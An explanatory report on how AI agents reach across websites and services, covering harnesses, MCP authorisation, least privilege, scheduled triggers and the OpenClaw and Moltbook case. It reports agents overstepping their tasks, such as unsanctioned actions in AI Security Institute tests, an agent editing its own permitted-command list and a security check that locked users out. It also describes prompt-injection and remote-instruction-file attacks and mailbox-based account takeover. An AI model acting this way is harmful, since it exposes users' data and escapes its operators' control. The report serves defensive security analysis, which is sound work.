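# How AI agents act across many websites and services, and what limits their reach

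## Agents, services and how far an agent can reach

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can take an action, receive the result and choose the next step. Agents write code, answer email and look things up on the web. Most of that work takes place on services, which are websites, applications or programming interfaces that each have one operator. An agent with access to several services can read on one and act on another. Its reach therefore depends on all its connections together, which no single service's operator can see in full.

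A freelance software developer might set up a personal assistant for herself. It reads six services: a web forum where people discuss her software, a news site, her mail, her calendar, a code host (a website where programmers store source code and discuss faults in it) and her social media account. It can write to the last four, so it can send mail, move appointments, comment on and change code, and post publicly under her name. She is its operator, the person or organisation that sets up an agent and gives it its task, tools and access.

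### The loop between model and services

A language model on its own only produces text. To send an email, it needs a harness, which is the software that holds its instructions, tools and credentials and carries out the model's requests. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the term has no agreed definition. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives a strict definition that requires four parts: the agent loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the model's context, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on making agent instructions work across harnesses, lists OpenClaw and Claude Code among widely used harnesses.

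*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

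Suppose the developer asks her assistant to tell everyone who reported a login bug that the fix is out. The model first outputs a request to search the code host, and the harness runs the search and appends the bug reports to the model's context. One report links to a forum thread, so the model then outputs a request for that thread. After a few more rounds, the harness posts a comment on the code host and sends four emails, all at the model's request. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message to the developer.

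Most such calls go through an API (application programming interface), which lets software use a service without its web pages. The service accepts a call because the harness attaches a credential (a password, key, token or logged-in session). Many harnesses get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a small program called an MCP server lists the operations it offers on a service. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that agents can discover these operations from many services while running, so users face a changing set of tools whose names may not make clear the consequences of using them.

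Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public MCP tools and sorted them into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. Tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, as estimated from download counts. Stein could not observe whether anyone called a tool after downloading it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that in 62.8% of the applications it could classify on this point, an enabled tool ran at the model's request without the user's approval.

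### Granted reach and actual reach

An agent's granted reach is the set of services its operator meant it to read from or act on. For the assistant, that is six services for reading and four for writing. An agent's actual reach is the set of services it can read from or act on, including through other systems, credentials it finds and accounts it creates.

Even on the first day, an agent may be able to reach services that its user didn't knowingly connect. If the code host rebuilds the developer's public website whenever a certain file changes, the assistant can publish on that website by changing the file, even though she never thought of the site as connected. An agent may also have several routes into a single service. Stein gives the example of Google Drive, which ChatGPT can access through a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's login, or code that it runs with the user's API tokens.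 Switching off the dedicated tool leaves the other two routes open.

Computer security has had this distinction for about half a century, under other names. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro separate a program's permissions, the objects it can access directly, from its authority, every effect it can cause directly or through other programs. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a file, but Alice does and sends him copies, so Bob has the authority to read it. Bishop and Snyder had already pointed out in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979) that a user who cannot get access to a file may still be able to get its contents.

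In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. To answer this, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the rule on who has access, whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on. This problem has already arisen with agents. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that could edit its own settings, including the list of commands it could run without asking.

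Miller and Shapiro add that permissions alone give only a cautious upper limit on authority. Knowing how the programs in between behave allows a tighter limit. For example, if Alice's program never forwards files, Bob can't get them through it. If a language model takes the place of Alice's program, nobody can count on it never forwarding files, since the same prompt may produce different outputs on different runs. The developer is safer assuming that her assistant may pass on anything it can.

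### Counting the paths

A cross-service path is a pair of different services where the agent can read from the first and write to the second. If the agent can read from R services, write to W, and do both on B, there are R×W ways to pair a source with a destination. In B of those pairs, the source and destination are the same service, so the number of cross-service paths is R×W − B. The assistant has 6×4 − 4 = 20 such paths.

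| Change to the assistant | R | W | B | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Gains a service that it can only read | 7 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Gains a service that it can read and write to | 7 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Loses the forum | 5 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Loses the social account | 5 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

A new service that the agent can both read from and write to adds R + W paths, here ten, because data can now flow to it from each of the R services the agent already reads, and from it to each of the W services the agent already writes to. An agent's eleventh connection therefore adds more paths than its third, though the setup screen may look the same both times.

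The count is crude because it gives the path from the news site to the calendar the same weight as the path from private mail to a public post, and it doesn't reflect how likely the agent is to use either. It also leaves out chains through a third service. For example, the assistant can copy a forum post into a bug report on the code host and, on a later run, read the report and mail its contents to someone. The example has 48 chains with one intermediate service, because any of the four writable services can be in the middle and 12 pairs of other services fit around each. Chains matter when someone closes a direct path, because a rule against mailing anything that comes from the forum may not catch the same text when it comes back from the code host.

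### What each service can see

In the login-bug errand, the forum's server log records a page request, the code host has a new comment from the developer's account, and the mail provider has four sent messages. The model's prompt, where the harness has appended the results of all the calls in order, records that the agent sent the emails because of what was on the forum. The operator and the company that runs the model may be able to read that prompt, but the three services cannot, and each service's records look like ordinary use by one person.

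A service that notices something wrong can restrict only what an agent does on that service. If the social platform closes the account, 12 of the assistant's 20 paths remain, or 15 if the assistant can still read public posts there without an account. Its credentials for mail, calendar and code host still work. Anything it read on the platform earlier may still be in its prompt or saved notes, and it could use that information on other services.

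### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial also contains the standard rule for limiting access, called least privilege. Every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects that a privilege has been misused.

To apply the rule, someone has to know what the job is. The developer of a phone app can settle its permissions before release, because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent gets its job from a user's instruction, and the next instruction may change it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that has to comment on one issue on GitLab, a code host. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but gives it no other access to the user's session. If the user then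 asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose its permission to write.

Operators tend to grant an assistant in advance all the access that any of its tasks might need. Miller and Shapiro's comparison of two Unix commands helps explain why. The copy command `cp` receives the names of two files as text, and since it could receive any names, it has to run with all of the user's access to the file system. With `cat`, the user can have the shell open the two files first, so the command needs access only to those two. Like `cp`, the assistant receives its instructions as text, so the operator gives it enough access for every task, and it has all of that access during each one.

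A sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a program's effects, only partly limits an agent's reach. Codex's sandbox covers the tool the agent uses to run commands on the user's machine. Bolin writes that it does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox like this could stop the developer's assistant from deleting files on her laptop, but not from sending an email with a valid credential, because the mail provider's computers send it.

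### The confinement problem

Even if the developer limited the assistant's access to exactly what it needs, the assistant would still hold her private mail while writing to other people. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general problem. When a customer hands data to a program that belongs to someone else, access control can keep the program away from all other data. The confinement problem is how to keep the program from passing on the data it received legitimately.

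Lampson listed ways a program could leak data. It might save the data to a file that the program's owner can open later, or send a message to another program. It might also encode data in the bill for its services, because the owner has to get a copy. A strict format for bills would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The program could also vary how heavily it used the machine, and another program running at the same time could read a signal from the changes in speed. Lampson called channels of this last kind covert, because nobody intended them for communication.

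A program that calls no other program cannot leak information, but Lampson judged such total isolation impractical. He proposed a weaker rule, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too. The customer should determine what goes into bills and covert channels. For example, the customer would work out the bill, and the program's owner could accept it or refuse the job. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

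The assistant cannot meet these conditions and still be useful. It calls other companies' services, which the developer cannot confine. Its legitimate channels carry free text, which can hold far more information than the digits of a bill. She could determine their contents by dictating every email and post, but then she would have little need for an assistant. Limiting how fast information can flow through these channels may not help much either. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a sender and receiver that can coordinate may do great harm with a single bit, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis.

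That argument is theoretical, and agents can disclose a lot of private information without covert channels. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran five models as agents on 389 tasks in a test environment with mail, a calendar, two chat systems, a social network and a knowledge base. With no safeguard, the agent's final action disclosed protected information in 46.8% of tasks on average, ranging from 33.4% for GPT-5.4 to 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A general instruction to be careful with private information lowered the average only to 43.0%. The scenarios deliberately include sensitive facts, so these figures are not rates for everyday use, but they show that agents can disclose protected information through messages and posts they have permission to send.

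### Three causes of excess reach

Suppose the developer's calendar lists a confidential meeting with a company that may buy her software, and one morning the meeting appears in a post on her social account. This could have happened in three different ways.

She may have given the assistant more access than it needed. Perhaps she wanted it only to draft posts, but also let it publish them because one setting covered both. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes similar cases, such as tools for summarising mail that can also delete and send it. Its entry on excessive permissions also describes access that is expanded as a tool gains features but isn't reduced when those features are removed.

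Another possibility is that outside text misled the assistant. A forum post could have contained a prompt injection, which is text placed in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues recount a demonstration against Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. A user asked it to look into an issue on GitHub. Planted text led it to another website where the user was logged in, and the user's personal details ended up on a third site, which the attacker controlled. Stein notes that such an attack works only if the agent comes across the text and has a tool with which to act on it. Telling agents to ignore all instructions in what they read would not solve the problem, because some of those instructions are useful. A tool's documentation is supposed to change what an agent does, and a bug report may rightly send the agent to another report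 that it depends on.

In the remaining case, nobody planted anything. The developer had asked the assistant to get her software more attention and meant it to publish posts, and the model produced one about the buyer because that served the goal. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, an article from autumn 2026, reports that agents took unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. These were cybersecurity tests, and setup mistakes had made some of the goals difficult or impossible to reach as intended, so the proportion is weak evidence of how assistants that manage calendars behave. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in what people left unsaid. That applies to the developer's request, which did not mention that the meeting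 was confidential. But the assistant still exceeded its task, because she had not meant it to announce the meeting.

If the assistant had been unable to publish, the meeting would have stayed private in all three cases, though in the third the developer would have lost a function she wanted. Screening forum posts for planted instructions would have helped only in the second case. A model that kept more strictly to its task might have prevented the third, but the unneeded permission in the first case would have remained, and anyone who later found a way to steer the agent could have used it.

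## How an agent monitors the web and decides when to act

The developer started the login-bug errand by sending her assistant a request. She could also have the assistant watch the code host and start such errands without her. But a language model does nothing between calls, so another program has to keep running, detect that a set time has come or that something has changed, and send the model a prompt. The model then decides whether there is anything to do.

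OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that spread quickly in January 2026, works this way. Peter Steinberger built it, and it was formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Willison (2026) reported in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that OpenClaw had over 114,000 GitHub stars at two months old. According to *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (Associated Press, 2026), it runs on the user's own hardware, can read and manage files directly, and connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal.

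On that machine, a program called the Gateway keeps the schedule and starts the model. OpenClaw's documentation page *How automations work* explains that saved schedules survive a restart but fire only while the Gateway is running. If the developer installed OpenClaw on her laptop, the checks would stop whenever she shut it down. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes a hosted alternative for the coding agent Claude Code. Routines run on Anthropic's servers, so they continue when the user's laptop is closed. They can start on a schedule or in response to an API call or a GitHub event.

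### Standing files and memory

When an OpenClaw agent wakes, the model normally receives a set of standing files along with information about the event that woke it. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists the files that the harness copies into the prompt at the start of a session. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md describes the agent's persona and limits, USER.md describes the owner, and MEMORY.md, if the agent has one, holds long-term memory. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that the model doesn't choose to read these files, because their text is already in the prompt when it starts. The agent can also edit them, so something it writes during one run may affect what it does weeks later.

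The files can grant authority in advance. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes standing orders, instructions usually kept in AGENTS.md that give the agent permanent authority over some kind of work. The developer might write that the assistant should answer every bug report within a day. It could then post comments without a further request from her. But a prohibition in these files is only guidance to the model. Similarly, deleting a tool from TOOLS.md, which contains notes on how to use the agent's tools, doesn't remove it from the agent.

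*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's operation into five stages: loading instructions and plugins, taking in input, reasoning about it with the help of memory, selecting tools and executing actions. OpenClaw's small core manages memory, planning and execution, while third-party plugins add other abilities. Deng and colleagues argue that defences aimed at a single stage miss attacks that develop over several. A developer chatting with the agent is present for the later stages and may notice a strange reply, but when a timer starts the run overnight, the agent can complete all five stages before she sees anything.

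### Timers

The simplest trigger is a timer. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* covers jobs that run once, at a fixed interval or on a calendar pattern. Suppose the developer wants a summary of new bug reports at nine every morning. She stores that request as the job's prompt. At nine the Gateway starts a fresh session, and the model receives the standing files and the prompt. A job can also run in an existing session, where the model also sees the earlier conversation.

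During the run the agent may use its usual tools, unless the owner gave the job a shorter list. Its final reply can go to a chat, to another program or nowhere.

A calendar pattern can run a job more often than its author intended. OpenClaw's scheduler runs a job with the pattern `0 9 15 * 1` at nine o'clock on the fifteenth of each month and on every Monday, which is five or six times a month. An author who meant only a fifteenth that falls on a Monday would expect one run a month at most. The extra runs are a nuisance if the job produces a summary, but a job that posts an announcement would post it every time.

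The owner can also let the agent influence its own schedule. During a run, the agent can propose when to check next, for example in 30 minutes, and the scheduler keeps the proposed time within the owner's limits.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a timer that prompts the model to check whether anything needs attention, rather than to do a particular job. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes how it worked earlier in 2026. Every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, the Gateway prompted the model to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. The prompt also included instructions not to revive old tasks from earlier chats, and to return a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The Gateway discarded that acknowledgement, so the owner received no message in that case.

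HEARTBEAT.md was a short checklist. A sample in the documentation has the agent scan the inboxes for anything urgent and, in the daytime, check in briefly with its owner. If the file was empty, OpenClaw skipped the heartbeat to save money. If the file was missing, the heartbeat still ran and the model decided what to do, so deleting the file would not have stopped the checks.

By default, the heartbeat ran in the agent's main session, so the model also received the conversation so far. OpenClaw's developers estimated that this used about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is 4.8 million tokens instead of at most 240,000. The full conversation helps the agent connect a new email to something its owner mentioned yesterday, but it also includes everything she said yesterday in the prompt of a run that can write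 to other services. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, offers the same choice through two commands. The company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that a heartbeat runs inside the current conversation, while a scheduled job starts a new session.

OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat, according to its *Heartbeat migration* as it stood in late November 2026. An upgrade tool turns each existing heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job, and a new installation gets one job called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes and reports to the owner by direct message. OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md during a run. Instead, each job has its own notes, which the agent can update during that job without gaining access to other jobs. The model still receives an open-ended prompt every half hour. The main change is that the owner can list, edit and delete the check like any other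 job.

### Messages from other services

Checking every 30 minutes can delay the agent's response to an event, and it wastes work when nothing has happened. Many services can instead send a webhook, a web request that one program sends to another when an event occurs. The code host could send one to the developer's Gateway whenever someone files a bug report. OpenClaw accepts a webhook only with a secret token. The sender can use the webhook to add a short notice to the main session, such as a notice that new mail has arrived, or to start a separate session with the webhook's text as the prompt.

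When a timer starts an agent, the prompt comes from the owner. But if the agent also runs whenever a bug report is filed on a public project, any stranger can trigger it and write part of what the model reads. By default, OpenClaw wraps webhook text in what its documentation calls safety boundaries, but the model still reads the text, which can steer the agent.

Some services send no notifications, but a small script can check them for changes. OpenClaw lets a script run as often as every 30 seconds, compare what it finds with what it saved last time, and start the model only if something has changed. The model then receives the job's prompt with the script's message attached. At that rate, the script runs 2,880 times a day, possibly without a single call to the model. Nous Research's *automate with cron* gives a similar recipe for checking a web page every hour. The script computes a short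 fingerprint of the page, and if it differs from the last one, the model receives the first 2,000 characters of the new page and explains why the change might matter.

A script is cheap to run and predictable, but it detects only what its author anticipated. A script that watches a competitor's price page will report a new price but miss a merger announced on another page. Scripts can also fail silently. OpenClaw's developers advise users to write scripts that report failures as well as successes, because a script that sends nothing when its check breaks appears to be working.

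### Mail and chat

Incoming mail can start an agent in the same way. OpenClaw can receive a notice from Google when a message reaches a Gmail inbox. For other mail accounts, it has a plugin that starts the agent only for approved senders, which prevents most strangers from triggering a run. The plugin reads each message in a separate session, so a stranger's message stays out of the main conversation.

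The model normally sees a chat message together with the earlier conversation. OpenClaw's developers strongly recommend setting a list of people whose WhatsApp messages the agent will accept. If a message arrives while the agent is working, OpenClaw by default inserts it into the current run. A tool that is already running continues, but the harness skips the queued tool calls and shows the model the new message. If the developer writes "wait, don't send those", the assistant may still have time to stop the third email, but not the one it is already sending.

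### Moltbook, where agents return on a schedule

Moltbook, launched in late January 2026, is a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, used the parts of OpenClaw described above to bring agents to the site and keep them coming back.

Willison reproduced the procedure for joining Moltbook as it stood on 30 January. The owner sends her agent a link to a skill file on the site. In OpenClaw, a skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that lets an agent do something new. The agent reads the file, saves it and a few others in its skills folder, and registers an account through Moltbook's API. It then gives its owner a link to claim the account, and she posts a tweet to prove that the agent is hers. The skill file also contains commands for reading and writing posts and for creating new communities.

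A later part of the file has the agent add an entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md. The entry is an instruction to fetch a second file from Moltbook, follow it and record the time if at least four hours have passed since the last visit. OpenClaw's heartbeat runs every half hour, and each time the model reads the entry and checks how long it has been since the last visit. As a result, it goes back to Moltbook for instructions every four to four and a half hours.

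Operators can replace this routine with their own. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers woke their agents every 20 minutes and gave them a seven-step checklist that began with reading notifications and answering comments. Each agent completed about 400 sessions in a week. *When Agents Talk* (2026) stresses how much owners' files determine what agents believe, how they write and which topics they take up, although some owners give their agents much more freedom than others.

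### Instructions fetched afresh

Willison singled out the four-hourly fetch as a danger. If Moltbook's owner turned against its users, or someone broke into the site, the owner or intruder could change the file to give new instructions to every agent that fetched it. If visits were spread evenly over time, about half of the running agents that followed the routine would read the new file within two and a quarter hours, and the rest within four and a half.

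The agent reads other users' posts only as material, and a careful model may refuse to follow an instruction it finds in one. Instructions in the remote file carry more authority, because the entry in HEARTBEAT.md directs the agent to follow that file, and OpenClaw's own prompt instructed the agent to follow HEARTBEAT.md strictly. The model might still refuse a plainly harmful order, but it could accept a modest request as part of the site's routine, such as including a summary of the owner's current work in the next post.

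Such an instruction could also involve the agent's other connections, such as its owner's mail and calendar. The server could send different files to different agents, or restore the old file a few hours later, so an owner who checked the address afterwards might find nothing unusual.

A break-in was a realistic possibility, though these accounts contain no evidence that anyone misused the file. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, reporters revealed four days after launch that a misconfigured database had left the site's backend open to the public. Anyone could take an agent's access token and pose as that agent. Moltbook went offline for a time, closed the gap and replaced the tokens.

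### How many agents used Moltbook

Published figures for Moltbook's size range from thousands to millions because they measure different things. Moltbook's homepage showed the number of registrations, which was over 2.8 million in the copy reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted the accounts behind the posts and comments they collected through the API. The usual figure for the number of people behind the accounts comes from the security company Wiz, as cited in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

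| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the homepage, 30 January | 32,912 | Willison |
| Agents on the homepage, some weeks later | over 2.8 million | *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* |
| Agents seen through the API, 27 January to 29 March | 175,036 | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
| Agents that posted or commented during data collection | 184,909 | *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* |
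| Agents active in the busiest week | nearly 124,000 | *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* |
| Human operators, when 1.5 million agents had registered | about 17,000 | Wiz, in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* |

The two counts of active agents agree fairly well and suggest that about nine in ten registered accounts never posted. Wiz's figure works out to 88 registered agents per person. The number of agents active each week fell quickly after the launch, by more than a factor of ten.

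Even the active accounts were not all agents that woke on a heartbeat. Moltbook did not verify that an account belonged to an agent, and *When Agents Talk* describes people who bypassed its checks to send spam in bulk. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of its data acted at irregular intervals, typically less than four minutes apart. The busiest account took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which suggests a script posting in bulk. Irregular timing alone is weak evidence that an account was not an agent on a heartbeat, though. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists ordinary reasons for an agent to act off schedule, including a mention by another user, a webhook or a retry after an error.

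None of these figures measures how many agents fetched instructions from Moltbook every few hours. That number could be well below the count of active accounts, because a spam script can post without fetching the file. It could also include agents missing from that count, which visited and followed the file but posted nothing.

### Both projects in late 2026

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, and OpenClaw has remained in active development, with its developers still revising the documentation in November. Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. bzh.life's *Meta придбала соцмережу для ШІ-ботів Moltbook*, a Ukrainian report based on Axios, adds that existing users could stay, though Meta said this might be temporary. It is unclear whether the site still runs in its original form.

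The sale shows that control of a remote instruction file can change hands without anything going wrong. An agent set up in January that still followed the routine after the deal closed would have been taking instructions from an address Meta owned, and the agent's owner would not have had to approve anything.

### Choices in the design of monitoring

Moltbook could have avoided the fetch, because its installation procedure already saved a copy of the heartbeat file on the owner's machine. The agent could have followed that copy until the owner chose to replace it, which would have let her read any new version first. But the site could then no longer correct a faulty command for everyone at once, or ask all agents to visit less often when its servers are overloaded. A local copy also stays fixed only if the agent cannot change it, and OpenClaw's documentation suggested a line telling the agent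 to replace a stale HEARTBEAT.md with a better one.

A digital signature is another safeguard, which lets the harness check that the holder of a secret key approved exactly this file. The commands that Willison reproduced download plain text and check no signature. If they had checked one, an intruder on Moltbook's server could not have passed off a new file as genuine without also stealing the key. A signature would not have protected against the site's owner, who holds the key and can sign any file. Signatures also work only if the harness requires them, and Deng and colleagues note that OpenClaw let users turn off its signature checks for plugins.

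The interval between checks affects both cost and the time available to catch a mistake. If agents check every four hours and someone notices a bad file an hour after it appears, about three quarters of them have not yet read it, whereas all of them would have read it if they checked every 30 minutes. Frequent checks are safer when a fixed script does the checking and starts the model only when it finds a change the owner specified, because the script will not follow new instructions from a page it reads.

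The choice that most affects an agent's reach is whether a monitoring run may act or only notify a person. This is easy to get wrong in OpenClaw, because an owner can set a job to deliver its result nowhere, but that setting covers only the model's final reply. The agent can still call its tools during the run and, if a chat connection is available, send messages. A prompt that asks the agent only to report works only if the model complies. In one of Deng and colleagues' demonstrations, a request for a basic security inspection led the agent to change the firewall and restart services until nobody could access the system.

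A job that only notifies therefore needs few tools. The developer's assistant has 30 cross-service paths when a chat app is added as its seventh service. A monitoring job that can read all seven services but write only to her chat has six paths, all leading to her.

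## How an agent acts on other services and posts in public

A monitoring job that only sends the developer a chat message leaves the next step to her. For the assistant to take that step itself, other companies' services have to accept its requests. Suppose it notices that a fix is out and starts to comment on the bug report. The model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments, here the report number and the text of the comment. The harness checks that it has that tool and builds a web request. The sample MCP request in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* consists of the protocol version, a label marking it as a tool call, the name of the tool ("search"), one argument (the search term "otters") and a few details about the program that sent it.

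The harness then adds the credential, usually in a header, which is a labelled line ahead of the request's main content. The model doesn't need to see the credential. The code host looks up the credential's account, checks that the account is allowed to comment on the project, and stores the comment under the developer's name. The harness then adds the host's reply to the model's prompt.

A service can also refuse a request, usually with the code 401 if the credential is missing, invalid or expired, and 403 if the credential is valid but doesn't cover the operation. The model receives the refusal as text, like any other result, and chooses what to do next. It might tell the developer or try to post the comment through a different tool. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on what other routes the agent has to the same service.

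### A fixed key

The simplest credential is a fixed key, a long string that a service issues once and the harness sends with every request. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) found that the official MCP servers of GitHub, the payment company Stripe and Grafana, which makes monitoring dashboards, worked this way. Each server took a key or token when it started and acted under that one identity until it stopped. If five colleagues share such a server, the service's records show one account for all of them.

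Some services let the owner limit a key to certain operations, while others issue one key for the whole account. Anyone who obtains a copy of either kind can use it, usually until somebody revokes it. Revoking a key also cuts off every other program that uses it, so owners have a reason to delay.

### A token that the user delegates

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to her account without giving it her password. The MCP specification, *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), sets out how this works for agents. The developer owns the account, and a client in her harness sends requests on her behalf to an MCP server. An authorisation server, which may be run by the same company as the MCP server or by another, interacts with the developer and issues the access tokens.

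The client first sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and points to a document that lists its authorisation servers. The client picks one, identifies itself, and creates a one-time secret. It then opens the authorisation server's page in the developer's browser, sending only a scrambled form of the secret, and she logs in and approves the access. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the client with a short code. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token, which it attaches to every later request. Someone who intercepted the code could not use it without the secret.

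A token's scope is the list of operations it permits. With the scope `files:read`, the assistant can read files but not change them. If it tries to change one, the MCP server should reply with a 403 and the name of the missing scope, and the client should then ask the developer to approve a new token. The specification advises the client to request all its earlier scopes along with the new one, so that other operations keep working. As a result, access tends to accumulate. An assistant that edits a file on Tuesday can still edit files on Wednesday, when it only needs to read them.

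The first token may grant more access than the task requires. If the server's refusal includes no scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, so the developer depends on the people who wrote the list to keep to that minimum.

A token also has an intended recipient. The client must name the MCP server it wants the token for, and that server must check that the authorisation server issued the token for it. The calendar server therefore cannot use the token it receives from the assistant to access the code host. According to a security note from Model Context Protocol (2026), this binding works only where the authorisation server supports it.

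Finally, WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes access tokens as short-lived, which makes a stolen copy less useful. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without asking the developer again, so the assistant can keep working after the first one expires. An assistant that runs overnight depends on this, since the developer isn't awake to log in.

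These controls don't restrict what the assistant writes in a comment it has permission to post, and scopes can be broad. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes access for current agents as all or nothing. To let an agent create one calendar event, the user has to give it access to the entire calendar API, so it can also read and change existing events. Hypothetically, if the user then asked it to find room for a meeting, it might delete an existing event, even without an attacker or a stolen token.

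### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Without a common protocol, connecting ten harnesses to fifty services would take up to 500 separate connectors. With MCP, each harness needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of 60 programs. Developers have adopted MCP widely. Its July 2026 release announcement reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems can download the same library many times, so this is not a count of users.

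The revision released that month, which WorkOS described as current in September, leaves authorisation optional. Servers that the client contacts over the web should follow the OAuth rules if they support authorisation. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange text directly with the harness should instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. If the developer installs a local MCP server for her code host, she may well be using a fixed key again.

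A web-based server that follows the specification must reject expired tokens and tokens issued for anyone else, and must not pass a client's token on to another service. The server therefore needs a second credential to act on the service behind it. peteski22 argued that an earlier version of the specification forbade passing tokens on but offered no standard way to get that second credential, and that this pushed developers towards fixed keys.

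Some of the July changes make it harder to trick a client into giving a credential to the wrong party. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client must now check the authorisation server's identifier when the reply contains one. A client must also register again when the authorisation server changes, because Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids it to reuse one server's client credentials with another. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* calls these fixes worthwhile but notes that the specification still does not cover agent identity, permission for each request, delegation or audit. If the developer's assistant passed half of an errand to a second agent, the code host would have no standard way to tell which agent wrote a comment.

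### A logged-in browser

An agent that works through a browser doesn't need an API. The harness shows the model a page, the model outputs a click or some text to type, and the browser carries it out. If the developer is already logged in, the browser sends the cookie that identifies her to the site, so nobody has to issue a new credential or approve a scope.

The agent can then do whatever she could do by clicking, on every site where that browser is logged in. It also reads more than the task requires. Sharma and Grossman note that an agent checking one appointment receives the whole calendar page, including other entries and personal details. To their knowledge, their system was the first to control a browser agent's access to individual items on a page, which suggests such limits were rare in early 2026.

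When an agent uses a developer's logged-in browser, its actions look to the service like part of her own session. The service may detect unusually fast or regular clicks, but closing the session locks her out too. The developer has more control than the service because she can give the agent a separate browser that is logged in only to the sites it needs.

### A command line

An agent with a command line can run programs that send web requests, so the tools listed in its harness don't limit which services it can contact. It can try any address its network allows, using credentials its operator supplied or, as in some incidents of 2026, credentials it found. Without credentials, it can still read public pages, fill in forms and call APIs that don't require an account. The service then records little more than a network address.

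| Route | What the agent can reach | Whose name appears | Who can restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API with a fixed key | Whatever the key permits on one service | The account that owns the key, even if several people share it | The account's owner or the service, by limiting or revoking the key |
| API with a delegated token | The operations in the token's scope on one service, until it expires and nobody renews it | The user's account; the authorisation server also knows the client program | The user when she approves it, the authorisation server and the service |
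| Logged-in browser | Everything the user can see and do on each site where it is logged in | The user, normally with no sign of the agent | The operator, by choosing the logins; each service, by closing the session |
| Command line | Any address the network allows, with any credential at hand | The account behind the credential, or nobody | Whoever runs the machine or its network; each service for its own part |

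Where an agent has several of these routes to one service, as ChatGPT has to Google Drive, the loosest one sets the limit.

### How one connection leads to others

Access to some services can let an agent gain access to others. A mailbox is the clearest case, because many services let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. Anyone who can read the email and open the link can choose a new password. An agent that can read a user's mail and use a browser can therefore take over accounts the user never connected to it, even without permission to send mail.

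Suppose she has registered 20 other accounts with that address, and none requires further proof, such as a code from her phone. The assistant could then read from 26 services instead of six and write to 24 instead of four, which would increase the number of cross-service paths from 20 to 600. A password reset is easy to notice because the old password stops working. But some services email a login link instead, which an agent could use without changing her password.

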